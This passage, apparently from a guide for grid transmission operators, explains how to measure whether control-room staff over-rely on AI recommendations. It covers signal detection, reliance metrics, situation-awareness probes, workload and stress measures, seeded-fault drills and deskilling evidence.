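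Operators may accept wrong advice because they can't see what is wrong with it, or because they have doubts but are reluctant to reject it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating these causes with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity (how well people can detect an error) from response bias (how readily they report one).

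Imagine that each proposal strikes the operator as more or less suspicious. Wrong proposals seem more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The operator rejects everything above a certain threshold of suspicion. Rejecting a wrong proposal counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, so the operators in the example have a hit rate H of 0.40 and a false alarm rate F of 0.05. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve:

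d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = 0.95

The sensitivity d′ measures how far apart right and wrong proposals seem to the operator, on average. When d′ is zero, the operator rejects wrong proposals no more often than right ones. The criterion c is the operator's threshold for rejecting a proposal. When c is zero, the threshold lies halfway between the averages for right and wrong proposals. When c is positive, a proposal has to look more suspicious than that midpoint before the operator rejects it, so a c of 0.95 indicates a bias towards accepting.

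Comparing three hypothetical crews with the same override rate shows how much this adds. Crew A is from the earlier example, and team accuracy depends on the same assumptions as it did there.

| Measure | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected, of 180 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Override rate | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
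| False acceptance rate | 60% | 90% | 15% |
| Team accuracy | 89.5% | 83.5% | 98.5% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 0.10 | 3.81 |
| c | 0.95 | 1.33 | 0.87 |

Crew B is no better than chance at choosing which proposals to reject. Crew C never rejects a right one, so its false alarm rate is 0, and z has no finite value for a rate of 0 or 1. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people judging images of hazardous and safe scenes, uses a standard correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. Crew C's false alarm rate then becomes 0.5/180.

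A bias towards accepting can be reasonable. When nine in ten proposals are right, an operator should want good evidence before rejecting one. How much evidence depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Crew A's existing threshold is the best one for its sensitivity if accepting wrong advice is about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If it is nine times as harmful, the best threshold is c = 0. The crew would then catch about 15 of the 20 wrong proposals instead of 8, but it would also reject about 44 right ones instead of 9.

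Telling operators to be more suspicious therefore makes them reject more right proposals, whereas helping them tell right proposals from wrong ones improves both figures. If better displays raised crew A's d′ to 2.5 and the criterion stayed the same, the crew would catch about 12 wrong proposals and reject only two or three right ones. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people who oversee AI do worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or spread across several systems, so a low d′ may be due to the control room's screens. An operator who has to compare a proposal on one monitor with an outage list on another can miss a conflict that would be obvious on a single screen.

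Benk and Miller used the same distinction in the word-puzzle experiment, where accuracy was unchanged but the standard of evidence was lower. For a TSO, the method has two weaknesses. The formulas assume that right and wrong proposals vary equally in how suspicious they look, which may not be true of grid problems. The estimates are also rough when there are few wrong proposals. With 20 wrong proposals, for example, a false acceptance rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%.

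### What the operator would have done without the tool

When an operator accepts wrong advice, the tool may have talked them out of a good plan, or they may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. The acceptance table doesn't distinguish these cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish them by asking people for their own decision first, then showing the advice and letting them revise. They define two measures:

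relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected by following right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions that met wrong advice

Cases where the advice matches the person's first decision are excluded, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on their own judgment.

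Suppose crew A's operators wrote down a plan before each of the 200 recommendations. In 150 of the 180 cases with right advice, they already had the same plan as the tool and kept it. In the other 30, their own plan was wrong, and they switched to the tool's plan 21 times, so their relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%. In 12 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, their own plan was right, and they kept it 8 times, so their relative self-reliance is 8/12, or 67%. In the other 8 cases with wrong advice, they had already made the same mistake as the tool. They accepted 12 wrong recommendations in total, but the tool's advice caused the error in only 4 of them.

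If the operators instead had a correct plan in all 20 cases with wrong advice and abandoned it in 12, the acceptance table would be identical. But their relative self-reliance would be only 40%, and the tool would have caused all 12 errors. The TSO should mainly train its operators in grid analysis if the tool caused only 4 of the errors, but if it caused all 12, they know what to do and are deferring to the tool.

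The switch fraction, a simpler measure, doesn't show this either, because it counts corrections and mistakes alike. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the system's answer. In the version with 4 errors, people switched in 25 of 42 disagreements (60%); 21 of those switches were corrections and 4 were mistakes.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on members of the public, who decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 199 people in the analysis each judged 16 reviews, which the researchers chose so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

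| Measure | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The researchers take the self-reliance of 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But without explanations, participants also kept their own wrong answer in about 70% of cases when the advice was right, so they seem to have stuck to their first answer regardless of the advice. High self-reliance can therefore be stubbornness, and both measures are needed to show whether people are telling good advice from bad. With explanations, participants kept a wrong answer less often (61%) and a right answer about as often as without them, so the explanations seem to have helped a little.

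*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports the opposite pattern in another experiment. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A supplier who reported only the increase in relative AI reliance would mislead the TSO, even if the reported figure was accurate.

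Writing down a decision first may also make operators better at resisting bad advice than they would be on a normal shift, where the proposal appears together with the alarm. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this two-step procedure, and the review lists "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved their reliance. Operators also don't have time to write a first plan during a 15-minute overload. A TSO can collect first decisions when operators plan the next day and run other cases in the normal way, then compare the false acceptance rates. Some first plans will differ from the tool's plan even though both would work. The assessor should count those separately, because the two measures assume a single right answer.

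### Review time, reasons and taking over

Review time runs from when a proposal appears to when the operator decides. To interpret it, an assessor needs to know how long the checks take, for instance by timing an experienced colleague doing every check in the procedure. Suppose the checks take at least 90 seconds, and operators approve half of the proposals within 20 seconds. They cannot have completed the checks for those proposals, even if every approval was correct. Sometimes operators don't have enough time to follow the procedure. If they have 7 minutes to judge four options, and each option needs a 2-minute check, they can complete at most 88% of the checking.

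A short review is sometimes justified. Users of GridOptions skip the substation drawing when they already know a strategy, and an operator who has already worked out the proposed plan can recognise it at a glance. A long review may include an unrelated five-minute phone call. The log should therefore record which screens the operator opened and which simulations they ran, as well as the time. Comparing reviews of right and wrong proposals is also useful. If operators spend no longer on the wrong ones and open the same screens, they probably noticed nothing unusual.

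An operator who has judged an action should be able to give the reason for it. After the decision, with the tool's explanation hidden, the assessor can ask:

- Which overload or voltage problem does this action remove?
- What would have happened if you had done nothing?
- Which outage would be the most dangerous after the switch?
- What would have made you refuse?

The simulator provides the correct answers to the first three questions. Two experienced operators who don't know whether the proposal was right can score answers to the last. The third question is particularly useful if the tool's explanation doesn't contain the answer, because operators then can't repeat what they have just read. The assessor should ask about a random selection of decisions after the event. Requiring operators to justify every approval may be a good rule for the control room, but it would spoil the measurement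 because they would read proposals more carefully than usual.

Authority also includes being able to work without the tool. To measure how quickly an operator can take over, the assessor switches the tool off during a scenario and records when the operator notices, when they have a workable plan, and when the grid is back within its limits. For example, the tool might stop without warning just as a line overload begins, leaving the operator 15 minutes to clear it.

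| Milestone | Operator who had been using the tool | Operator who had been working without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the overload | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Has a workable plan | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Grid back within limits | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

Both operators finish in time, but the one using the tool has only one minute to spare. This operator took four minutes longer, three of them because they were slower to notice the problem. An alarm that sounds when the tool stops would therefore help more than extra training in redispatch. Researchers sometimes record only the time to the first action, but this favours people who act hastily, even an operator who opens the wrong breaker after 30 seconds and so has not taken over successfully.

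### Probing situation awareness

Operators can refuse a bad action only if they know enough about the grid to see that it is bad. Two methods test this knowledge during a scenario. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the 1980s. The assessor freezes the simulator at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation, then lets the scenario continue. The questions cover the three parts of situation awareness:

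| Part | Question for a grid operator | Correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which line in your area carries the highest load relative to its limit? | The measurements at the freeze |
| Understanding | Which single outage would now cause an overload? | Contingency analysis of that moment |
| Anticipating | Will the voltage at this substation be outside its range in 30 minutes if nobody acts? | The simulator, run forward without any action |

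The score is the share of correct answers, and the assessor should report it separately for each part. For example, operators might answer 90% of the perception questions correctly with and without the tool, while their score for anticipation drops from 70% to 40% when they use it. These operators can still read the screens but have left the thinking ahead to the software. A combined score would show only a modest decline.

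In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which the psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed with air traffic controllers in the 1990s, the assessor questions the operator while the scenario keeps running and the screens stay on. The assessor calls the operator, much as a neighbouring control room might, and asks whether they can take a question. The time the operator takes to say yes indicates how busy they are, and the time they then take to answer correctly indicates their situation awareness. An operator who knows the answer, or exactly where to look, replies in a few seconds, whereas one who has lost track has to search.

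Critics of SAGAT object that it tests memory, and that an operator with good displays doesn't need to remember every flow. They also worry that freezing the simulation interrupts the operator's train of thought. SPAM avoids the memory problem but adds a task to a busy shift, and operators may be slow to answer because they rightly deal with the grid first. Endsley reviewed the published studies in 2021 and found that SAGAT detected differences in situation awareness more reliably than SPAM and disturbed the work less. She invented SAGAT, but her conclusion rests on experiments by many other people.

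With either method, a question can alert the operator to the error being tested. An operator who has just been asked to name the most heavily loaded line may look at it again and notice that the tool's proposal would overload it. The assessor should therefore ask about many parts of the grid and ask no questions in some of the scenarios where the tool gives wrong advice. SAGAT can be used only in a simulator, because a live grid cannot be frozen. A TSO could use SPAM in a real control room during quiet hours, but that would reveal little about how well operators follow a disturbance.

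Operators who correctly answer questions about the state of the grid may still lack authority if they receive a proposal with two minutes left to act and no alternative. Poor answers are stronger evidence that operators lack authority, because someone who doesn't know which line is overloaded can hardly judge a plan to relieve it.

### Workload and trust questionnaires

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, is a questionnaire about workload. After a task, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. In the full version they also compare the six items in pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each of the 15 choices gives one point of weight:

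workload = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose an operator gives these ratings from 0 to 100:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 64. Many researchers leave out the comparisons and take the plain average, which is 48 here, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same method. The questionnaire takes a few minutes and doesn't interrupt the task. But operators give one rating for the whole scenario, so four frantic minutes in a calm hour may barely affect the result. They can also report only the work they did, so someone who skipped the checks will truthfully say the task was easy.

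Trust questionnaires vary more. Wenskovitch and colleagues adapted a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, in which people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover beliefs about whether the system is reliable, competent and understandable, as well as faith in the system and personal attachment to it. Viebahn and colleagues also built on Madsen and Gregor for TenneT's questionnaire, which averaged 69.2 out of 100, but they tailored it to GridOptions and focused on familiarity, confidence and acceptance. Because the questionnaires differ, a TSO can't conclude from the two results that operators trust GridOptions more than PNNL's participant trusted ACAT.

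Trust predicts behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People reported relying on the system less if they used the underlying evidence and more if they used its explanations. In the hotel review experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45), but people with explanations followed correct advice noticeably more often.

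An assessor also can't tell whether a trust rating is too high or too low without knowing how accurate the tool is. A more informative question is "Out of 100 recommendations like these, how many do you think are right?" If the tool is right 90 times, an operator who says 99 trusts it too much, and one who says 60 trusts it too little. The assessor can ask the same question about particular conditions, such as storms or planned outages, when the tool may be much less accurate than average.

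Low workload and high trust are what a TSO hopes for from a good tool. But these two imaginary operators give the same answers:

| Measure | Operator who decides | Operator who goes along |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, from 0 to 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Trust, from 0 to 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct reasons given | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Time to take over | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |

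An operator who still makes the decisions leaves the tedious calculations to the tool and has more attention for checking its proposals. This operator trusts the tool because most proposals pass the checks. An operator who goes along with the tool has an easy shift because they no longer check anything. They rarely discover an error, so they have no reason to trust the tool less, and their trust can even grow each time a wrong recommendation does no visible harm.

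High workload and low trust are also ambiguous. They may mean that the tool is a nuisance, or that the operators are taking their responsibility seriously. Viebahn and colleagues expect people with less trust to check the AI more, as long as their workload is low. The workload of 0.0 that three TenneT operators reported therefore suggests that the tool is convenient, but it is not evidence about their authority either way.

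Questionnaires are still useful for explaining test results. If the false acceptance rate rises in scenarios that operators rate as rushed, the TSO should look at the time budget. If it rises in scenarios they rate as easy, operators may be paying too little attention. Evaluation plans now contain many measures. AI4REALNET, for example, has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with protocols for workload, trust and user experience, according to CORDIS, the EU's information service on research projects. An assessor given such a long list should first look for results from tests in which the AI gave wrong advice.

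### Estimating stress from the heart

Heart signals give a continuous estimate of how hard someone is working, without any questions. The usual measure is heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. In the PNNL experiment the participant wore a chest harness that recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical signal of the heart. One of the measures was RMSSD, which the software calculates from the differences between successive intervals:

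RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences)

If the intervals between heartbeats are 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the successive differences are 50, −60 and 40, and the RMSSD is about 51 milliseconds. If the intervals are 800, 810, 805 and 812 milliseconds, the RMSSD is less than 8 milliseconds. The second heartbeat is more regular, which would suggest a higher mental workload. Wenskovitch and colleagues prefer variability to heart rate because, in earlier studies, heart rate sometimes rose with workload and sometimes fell.

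AI4REALNET has developed software that goes further. Its Human Assessment Module estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from the ECG, using a separate model for each person. To collect data for the model, the person goes through a session that AI4REALNET's *Human Assessment Module* describes in four stages:

1. They sit still for 10 minutes, which gives a baseline.
2. They do a reaction test in which they identify large or small letters on a screen.
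3. They speak in public and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel, a standard way of causing stress.
4. They repeat the reaction test.

The software combines the results of the reaction test in one score:

cognitive performance = accuracy / (average reaction time × standard deviation of reaction times)

The program then learns to predict this score from the ECG. In operation, it reads new heart data every 60 seconds and estimates stress and performance.

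The formula gives so much weight to speed and regularity that someone guessing at random can outscore a careful participant. A careful participant who gets 96% right, with an average reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 1,920. Someone who presses a button at random would get about 50% right, but with an average reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.05, they would score 3,333. Participants who try their best won't behave like this, but assessors need to identify operators who approve proposals quickly and at a steady pace without reading them.

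The estimates also may not carry over to a control room. Rodrigues, Paiva and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Impact and Psychophysiological Effects of Stress Using a Biomonitoring Platform*, used the underlying protocol with 11 air traffic controllers, whose work is similar in some ways. But identifying letters is very different from judging a redispatch, and fear of an audience may affect the heart differently from a cascade of alarms. Talking also changes breathing and therefore heart rhythm, and operators spend much of a disturbance on the telephone. AI4REALNET's test data are private, so outsiders can run the code but can't check the results.

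Even the use of personal models is open to question. *Generalised machine learning models outperform personalised models for cognitive load classification* (Anders, Bhaduri and Arnrich, 2025) reports better results in real-life settings from models trained on many people. A TSO could test the module on its own operators by checking whether they accept more wrong recommendations when the module estimates that their cognitive performance is low. If they don't, the estimate is of little use for judging whether operators still make the decisions.

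An ECG sensor hardly disturbs operators' work, but it does intrude on their privacy. They may fear that their employer will use a record of their stress in promotion decisions or incident investigations. The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If that rule covers stress estimates, a TSO would probably have to rely on the safety exception.

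AI4REALNET wants to use the module's estimates to help adjust the system's level of autonomy "without interacting with the operator", which it believes will increase trust and acceptance. INESC TEC, the Portuguese institute that leads the project, describes the outputs as being in a form that AI agents can use. Relieving an overloaded operator of routine work is a sensible aim, but the heart signal can't show whether a calm operator is in command of the situation or has stopped following it. A stressed operator may also be the only person in the room who has noticed that something is wrong.

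If the software takes over decisions whenever stress rises, it also changes the operator's formal authority during an incident. A TSO that wants this should list the conditions for a takeover in its table of decision rights and alert the operator on screen to every change. Otherwise an operator may still be checking a proposal for a substation that the software has already switched.

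## Testing for over-reliance on the tool

Over-reliance shows only when the tool is wrong, and a good tool may make no serious mistake during a week of testing. Assessors therefore plant errors, called seeded faults, in the tool's output or data during simulator sessions to see whether operators catch them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) recommends that organisations run "reliance drills" because research on over-reliance has not produced a standardised test.

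In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, from automation bias, which is using the system's output as a shortcut instead of looking at the evidence. They found both in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, so a test needs telephone calls and routine switching in the background. Without them, operators will catch faults that they would miss when busy.

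Experiments with AI advice may exaggerate how much professionals over-rely on it. Among the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Grid operators may therefore do better than most of the participants described below, though the pilots in older aviation experiments did badly at a task they knew well.

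### Acting on wrong advice

Researchers call it an error of commission when an operator acts on wrong advice from an automated aid. In the late 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues ran flight-simulator experiments with computer aids that were very reliable but not perfect. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) puts the rate of commission errors in this research at close to 100%. In one experiment, professional pilots received a false message about an engine fire. They shut down the engine although their other instruments showed no fire, and many later remembered a confirming signal that the simulator never produced.

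The effort needed to correct a suggestion also affects how much people rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. In a control room, approving a plan may take one click, while changing it means building another. An assessor can run the same fault with an easy and a laborious way of editing the plan. If operators catch more faults with the easy one, the TSO should change the software before retraining anyone.

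The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who work with AI, cites one study in which people depended more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they depended on it less. A TSO should therefore run the test under both its 15-minute and 30-minute deadlines.

A suitable fault can be based on the voltage rules in the manual that Wenskovitch and colleagues gave their participant. If the loss of a line would push a substation's voltage below 92% of its normal value, the operator has 15 minutes to correct the problem without shedding load. Load shedding becomes an option only below 90%, and only if the voltage might collapse. Operators usually check in turn whether there is a capacitor nearby, which would raise the voltage, whether there is a generator, and whether that generator is running or can start.

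In the test, the simulated voltage is 91%, and the tool recommends disconnecting customers. The assessor has marked an available capacitor as out of service in the tool's data, but the operator's own display shows it correctly. An operator who approves the disconnection has made the error. The assessor can tell from the log whether they skipped the check or opened the capacitor's status, saw the contradiction and deferred to the tool. The assessor should also ask which readings the operator relied on. If the operator remembers a reading that never appeared on the screen, the recommendation may have shaped the memory, as the fire message did for the pilots.

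Tests should let operators answer "I don't know." In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. In one of its studies, 853 people could not choose whether the advice appeared, which resembles how recommendations appear on a control room screen. On shift, operators who don't know what to do usually call a colleague or a neighbouring TSO. If they make fewer of these calls with the tool than without it, and their decisions are no better, the tool has probably made them overconfident.

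### Whether explanations and a first judgement help

Explanations, the remedy that suppliers offer most readily, can increase over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations led people to accept more recommendations, even wrong ones. It also cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

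A TSO can judge an explanation before testing it by considering how easily an operator could check it. An operator can check "This plan lowers the loading of line 12 by 14%" only by running a simulation, but can check "No capacitor is available at this substation" against the equipment display in a few seconds. In the voltage scenario, the second explanation would let the operator spot the tool's mistake, whereas a fluent paragraph about the danger of voltage collapse would make the wrong action more convincing. An assessor can give one group of operators the recommendation alone, a second group the recommendation with the checkable reason, and a third the recommendation with the fluent paragraph, then compare how many in each group approve the load shedding.

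More detail can help if operators can act on it. *AI Watchdog* also describes a data-analysis tool that divided its work into editable steps and assumptions, which made it easier for users to verify and steer the results. A grid tool could similarly list its assumptions about equipment, so that an operator could correct the capacitor's status and rerun the search.

Cognitive forcing, such as asking people for their own decision first, has reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. In the best-known experiment, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a TSO can expect complaints. In another study, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among those who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking.

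In a 15-minute emergency, it might be enough for the operator to name the problem and the type of remedy they expect before the proposal appears, rather than write a plan. In the voltage scenario, an operator who has just typed "low voltage, capacitor" would have a reason to question a proposal to shed load. No experiment has tested this with grid operators.

### Missing what the tool does not report

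An operator makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* reports that people in the flight-simulator research missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to flag. Newer experiments often leave this error out. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, counts only cases in which people followed wrong AI advice and leaves omissions to future research. This gap is serious for grid tools because operators may use them to avoid reading long tables of simulated outages.

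To test for omissions, the assessor removes one outage from the tool's analysis, such as a line loss that would overload the neighbouring line. The ordinary contingency table on another screen still lists the overload. Meanwhile, a field crew calls about planned maintenance and the tool correctly reports two minor problems elsewhere. The assessor records when the overload first appears in the table and when the operator first opens the table or mentions the problem.

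Missed overloads are weak evidence of over-reliance unless operators are also tested without the tool. Suppose six of ten operators miss an overload with the tool. If five of ten also miss it without the tool, the table is probably hard to read, but if only one does, the tool has probably drawn attention away from the table. Operators must also be able to find the fault from information they could reasonably consult.

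The most direct remedy is for the tool to display what it has not examined, such as "2,999 of 3,000 outages analysed", with the name of the missing one. Showing the tool's confidence level can also help. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continually updated confidence level had fewer stalls than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. The aid's accuracy changed with conditions, as a grid tool's does. But a confidence level covers only the advice the tool gives, so it can't warn operators about an outage missing from the analysis.

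A tool could also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that a TSO could copy. Each participant made eight decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions and displayed a message saying so. The last two decisions measured how readily participants accepted its advice afterwards. Abstention could backfire if operators conclude that any advice the tool does give must be right. A simulator trial could check for this by following two abstentions with a wrong recommendation.

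### Settling on the first option

A list of options protects operators from a bad recommendation only if they look beyond the first entry. Anchoring is the pull that an initial figure or suggestion has on later judgement. In a study published in 1997, Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton examined it in airline dispatchers and pilots planning routes around bad weather. An early suggestion from the computer made people more likely to choose a poor plan and also affected how they assessed the weather and the alternatives. The situation closely resembles the choice among switching strategies, since the participants were professionals with tools for exploring other plans.

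The seeded fault is a wrong ranking. The assessor changes the tool's scoring so that a plan that would overload a line after an outage moves from third place to first. All four plans and their figures stay on the screen. Half of the operators see the original order.

| Position of the weak plan | Operators who choose it |
|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 |
| Third | 3 of 20 |

In this made-up result, moving the plan to the top raised its share from 15% to 60%. The plan was identical, so its position caused the increase. The log might show that most operators simulated only the first plan, or that they simulated several and still preferred it. Operators who simulated only the first plan need more time or a shorter list. Those who simulated several may be anchored on the first plan or have misread the results.

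It is reasonable for operators to start at the top of the list when they have seven minutes for eight minutes of checks. A position effect does harm only if the ranking is sometimes wrong, so the assessor should find out how often the tool's first choice is the best one. Evaluative AI removes the recommendation but still has to list some option first. For day-ahead planning, the software could shuffle the order for each operator. In an emergency, shuffling would hide useful information, and a better safeguard might be to mark any plan that fails a simple test, such as N-1 security, wherever it appears in the list.

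### Approving out of habit

If a tool makes one serious mistake in 100 proposals and a proper check takes 90 seconds, an operator who checks everything spends two and a half hours to find one error. The other 99 checks confirm that the tool was right, and each makes the next one feel less necessary. The operator may then start accepting proposals routinely, which is called approval fatigue.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated a related effect in 1993 with a simulated cockpit. People who were also doing other tasks noticed failures of an automated monitor much less often when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. Rare errors are hard to find even for people who are looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained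 one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

If one proposal in ten is wrong in the simulator but only one in 100 is wrong in service, the false acceptance rate measured in the trial will probably make operators look more careful than they will be on shift.

A test for approval fatigue therefore needs a long series of correct proposals with one faulty proposal among them. Each correct proposal might move a phase angle regulator by one step to relieve a line. The faulty one looks the same but moves the regulator by three steps, which would overload the adjacent line. Half of the operators see it as their fifth proposal and the other half as their sixtieth. If 80% of the first group catch it and only 45% of the second, the approvals in between have probably had an effect, though tiredness could also contribute. To separate the two, a third group can do an hour of other work first and then see the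 faulty proposal as their fifth. Steadily shrinking review times are a further sign of approval fatigue, provided that operators also open fewer screens.

The simplest remedy is to reduce the number of requests, starting with those for harmless studies. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest mirroring, in which the software shows operators patterns in their own decisions so that they notice their biases. An operator might learn, for example, that they approved each of the last 30 requests in under ten seconds. This could restore some attention, or operators could learn to wait longer before approving requests without reviewing them more carefully.

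### Taking over without warning

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate. They have to monitor a process in which little happens, which people do poorly, and take over when something goes wrong. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A grid operator who takes over from a failed tool during an overload may have 15 minutes to both understand the state of the grid and clear the overload.

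Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much harm over-reliance does. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine work but made people perform worse when it failed. The loss was greatest when the automation selected actions, as a grid recommender does, rather than only analysing information. In a 2020 paper, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they did not find this trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear control room simulators. Nuclear crews train for failures and work in teams, so they resemble grid operators more closely than students in a laboratory do. But their procedures are unusually detailed, so a TSO should not assume that its own operators would do as well.

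The most revealing moment to stop the tool is halfway through a task. Suppose an operator has approved a plan with five switching steps, and an AI agent is carrying them out in the simulator. After the second step, the agent stops responding, and a line elsewhere trips. The screen still shows the complete plan. Before doing anything else, the operator has to find out which steps have taken effect, because the rest of the plan may now be harmful. An operator who has lost track may repeat a step, skip one, or continue with step three without a new calculation. Another warning sign is spending several minutes trying to restart the agent while the overload continues.

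Earlier warning is a possible remedy. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design by Marot and colleagues in which an AI agent raises an alarm when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that the operator can get involved before a failure. The assessor can compare how well operators recover when the agent stops suddenly and when it stops after ten minutes' notice. If they recover well only with notice, their authority depends on the agent detecting when it is likely to fail. The assessment must therefore include a run in which the agent's confidence stays high until it fails.

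### Losing manual skill

Bainbridge also warned that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so even an experienced operator who has to take over may have had little practice for years. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' skills in handling the controls and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation display. Grid operators need mainly mental skills, since the hard part of relieving an overload is working out what to switch.

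The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected growths on the live video. Two studies have measured how well doctors work without such software after using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises the first, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish centres. The second is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

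| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Counts as a success | At least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not part of this comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
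| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found fewer growths afterwards. The Polish study found a clear decline, but it compared two three-month periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so other changes could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors with this heavier workload might have found fewer growths even if their skills had not changed.

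The Norwegian trial found no significant loss, but it does not rule one out. The intervals for the two experienced groups overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate decline would fit both studies. The software also made no significant difference to what the experienced Norwegian doctors found, and people who gain little from a tool may not rely on it enough to lose much. Some inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about each of them.

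These results transfer poorly to the grid. A doctor looks for growths several times a day, whereas an operator may face a difficult overload a few times a year and has to reason through it. The Norwegian design is still a good model, because Pedersen and colleagues measured the same people before, during and after they used the software. A TSO that doesn't test its operators before introducing a tool cannot later show whether their skills have declined.

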